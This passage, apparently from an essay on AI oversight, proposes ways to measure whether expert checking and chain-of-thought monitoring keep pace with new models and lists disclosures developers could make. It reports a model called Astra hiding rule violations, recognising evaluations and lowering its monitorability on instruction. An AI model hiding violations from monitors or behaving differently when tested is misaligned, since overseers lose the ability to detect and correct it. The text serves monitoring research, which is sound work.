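One useful measure would be the share of flaws that experts find. Researchers could repeat the experiment proposed earlier on work by each new generation of models, giving comparable experts the same number of hours and the best AI tools available at the time, and using larger tasks as models become able to do more. If the share stayed the same, checking would be keeping pace with the models. If it fell even as the experts' tools improved, that would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists' view than one investigation provides.

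A second measure is expert hours per verified result. Suppose experts spend an hour on each of 100 reports from an older model and confirm 20 vulnerabilities, or five hours per vulnerability. They then spend three hours on each of 100 reports from a newer model and confirm 90, or about 3.3 hours per vulnerability. A maintainer would notice that each report took three times as long to check, but the time per confirmed vulnerability would have fallen by a third. The total hours should include time spent on false reports and on correcting the AI tools' mistakes.

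Neither measure covers agents' conduct, so researchers would also need to plant known misconduct in large sets of agents' transcripts and measure how much of it investigators find in a week. Repeating this with each generation of agents and analysis tools would be the most direct test of Greenblatt's claim, but it would be expensive, as the Hugging Face investigation was.

Davies and Bearman propose five things for developers to disclose about each model:

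- whether qualified outsiders can see its raw reasoning and relevant details of its architecture
- how readable its reasoning is, on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow)
- how it scores on tests for all three kinds of unfaithful reasoning
- what share of harmful behaviour gets past its monitors
- how much better monitors do with the reasoning than with actions alone

Each of the three leading developers discloses some of this, but none discloses all. The last figure can shrink either because the reasoning has become less informative or because monitoring of actions has improved. With Astra, the reasoning revealed less. The actions revealed more, partly because Astra hid its violations less skilfully than Sol had in one test.

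Models that recognise a test could also distort these measurements. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's measured monitorability fell when OpenAI told it to be less monitorable, but it couldn't raise the score when told to be more monitorable. Researchers would therefore need to compare test results with what monitors catch and miss in ordinary use.

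OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave it much less confident that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The company says it won't accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It gave no figure for that limit when it released Astra, so outsiders can't yet tell how close the model came to it.
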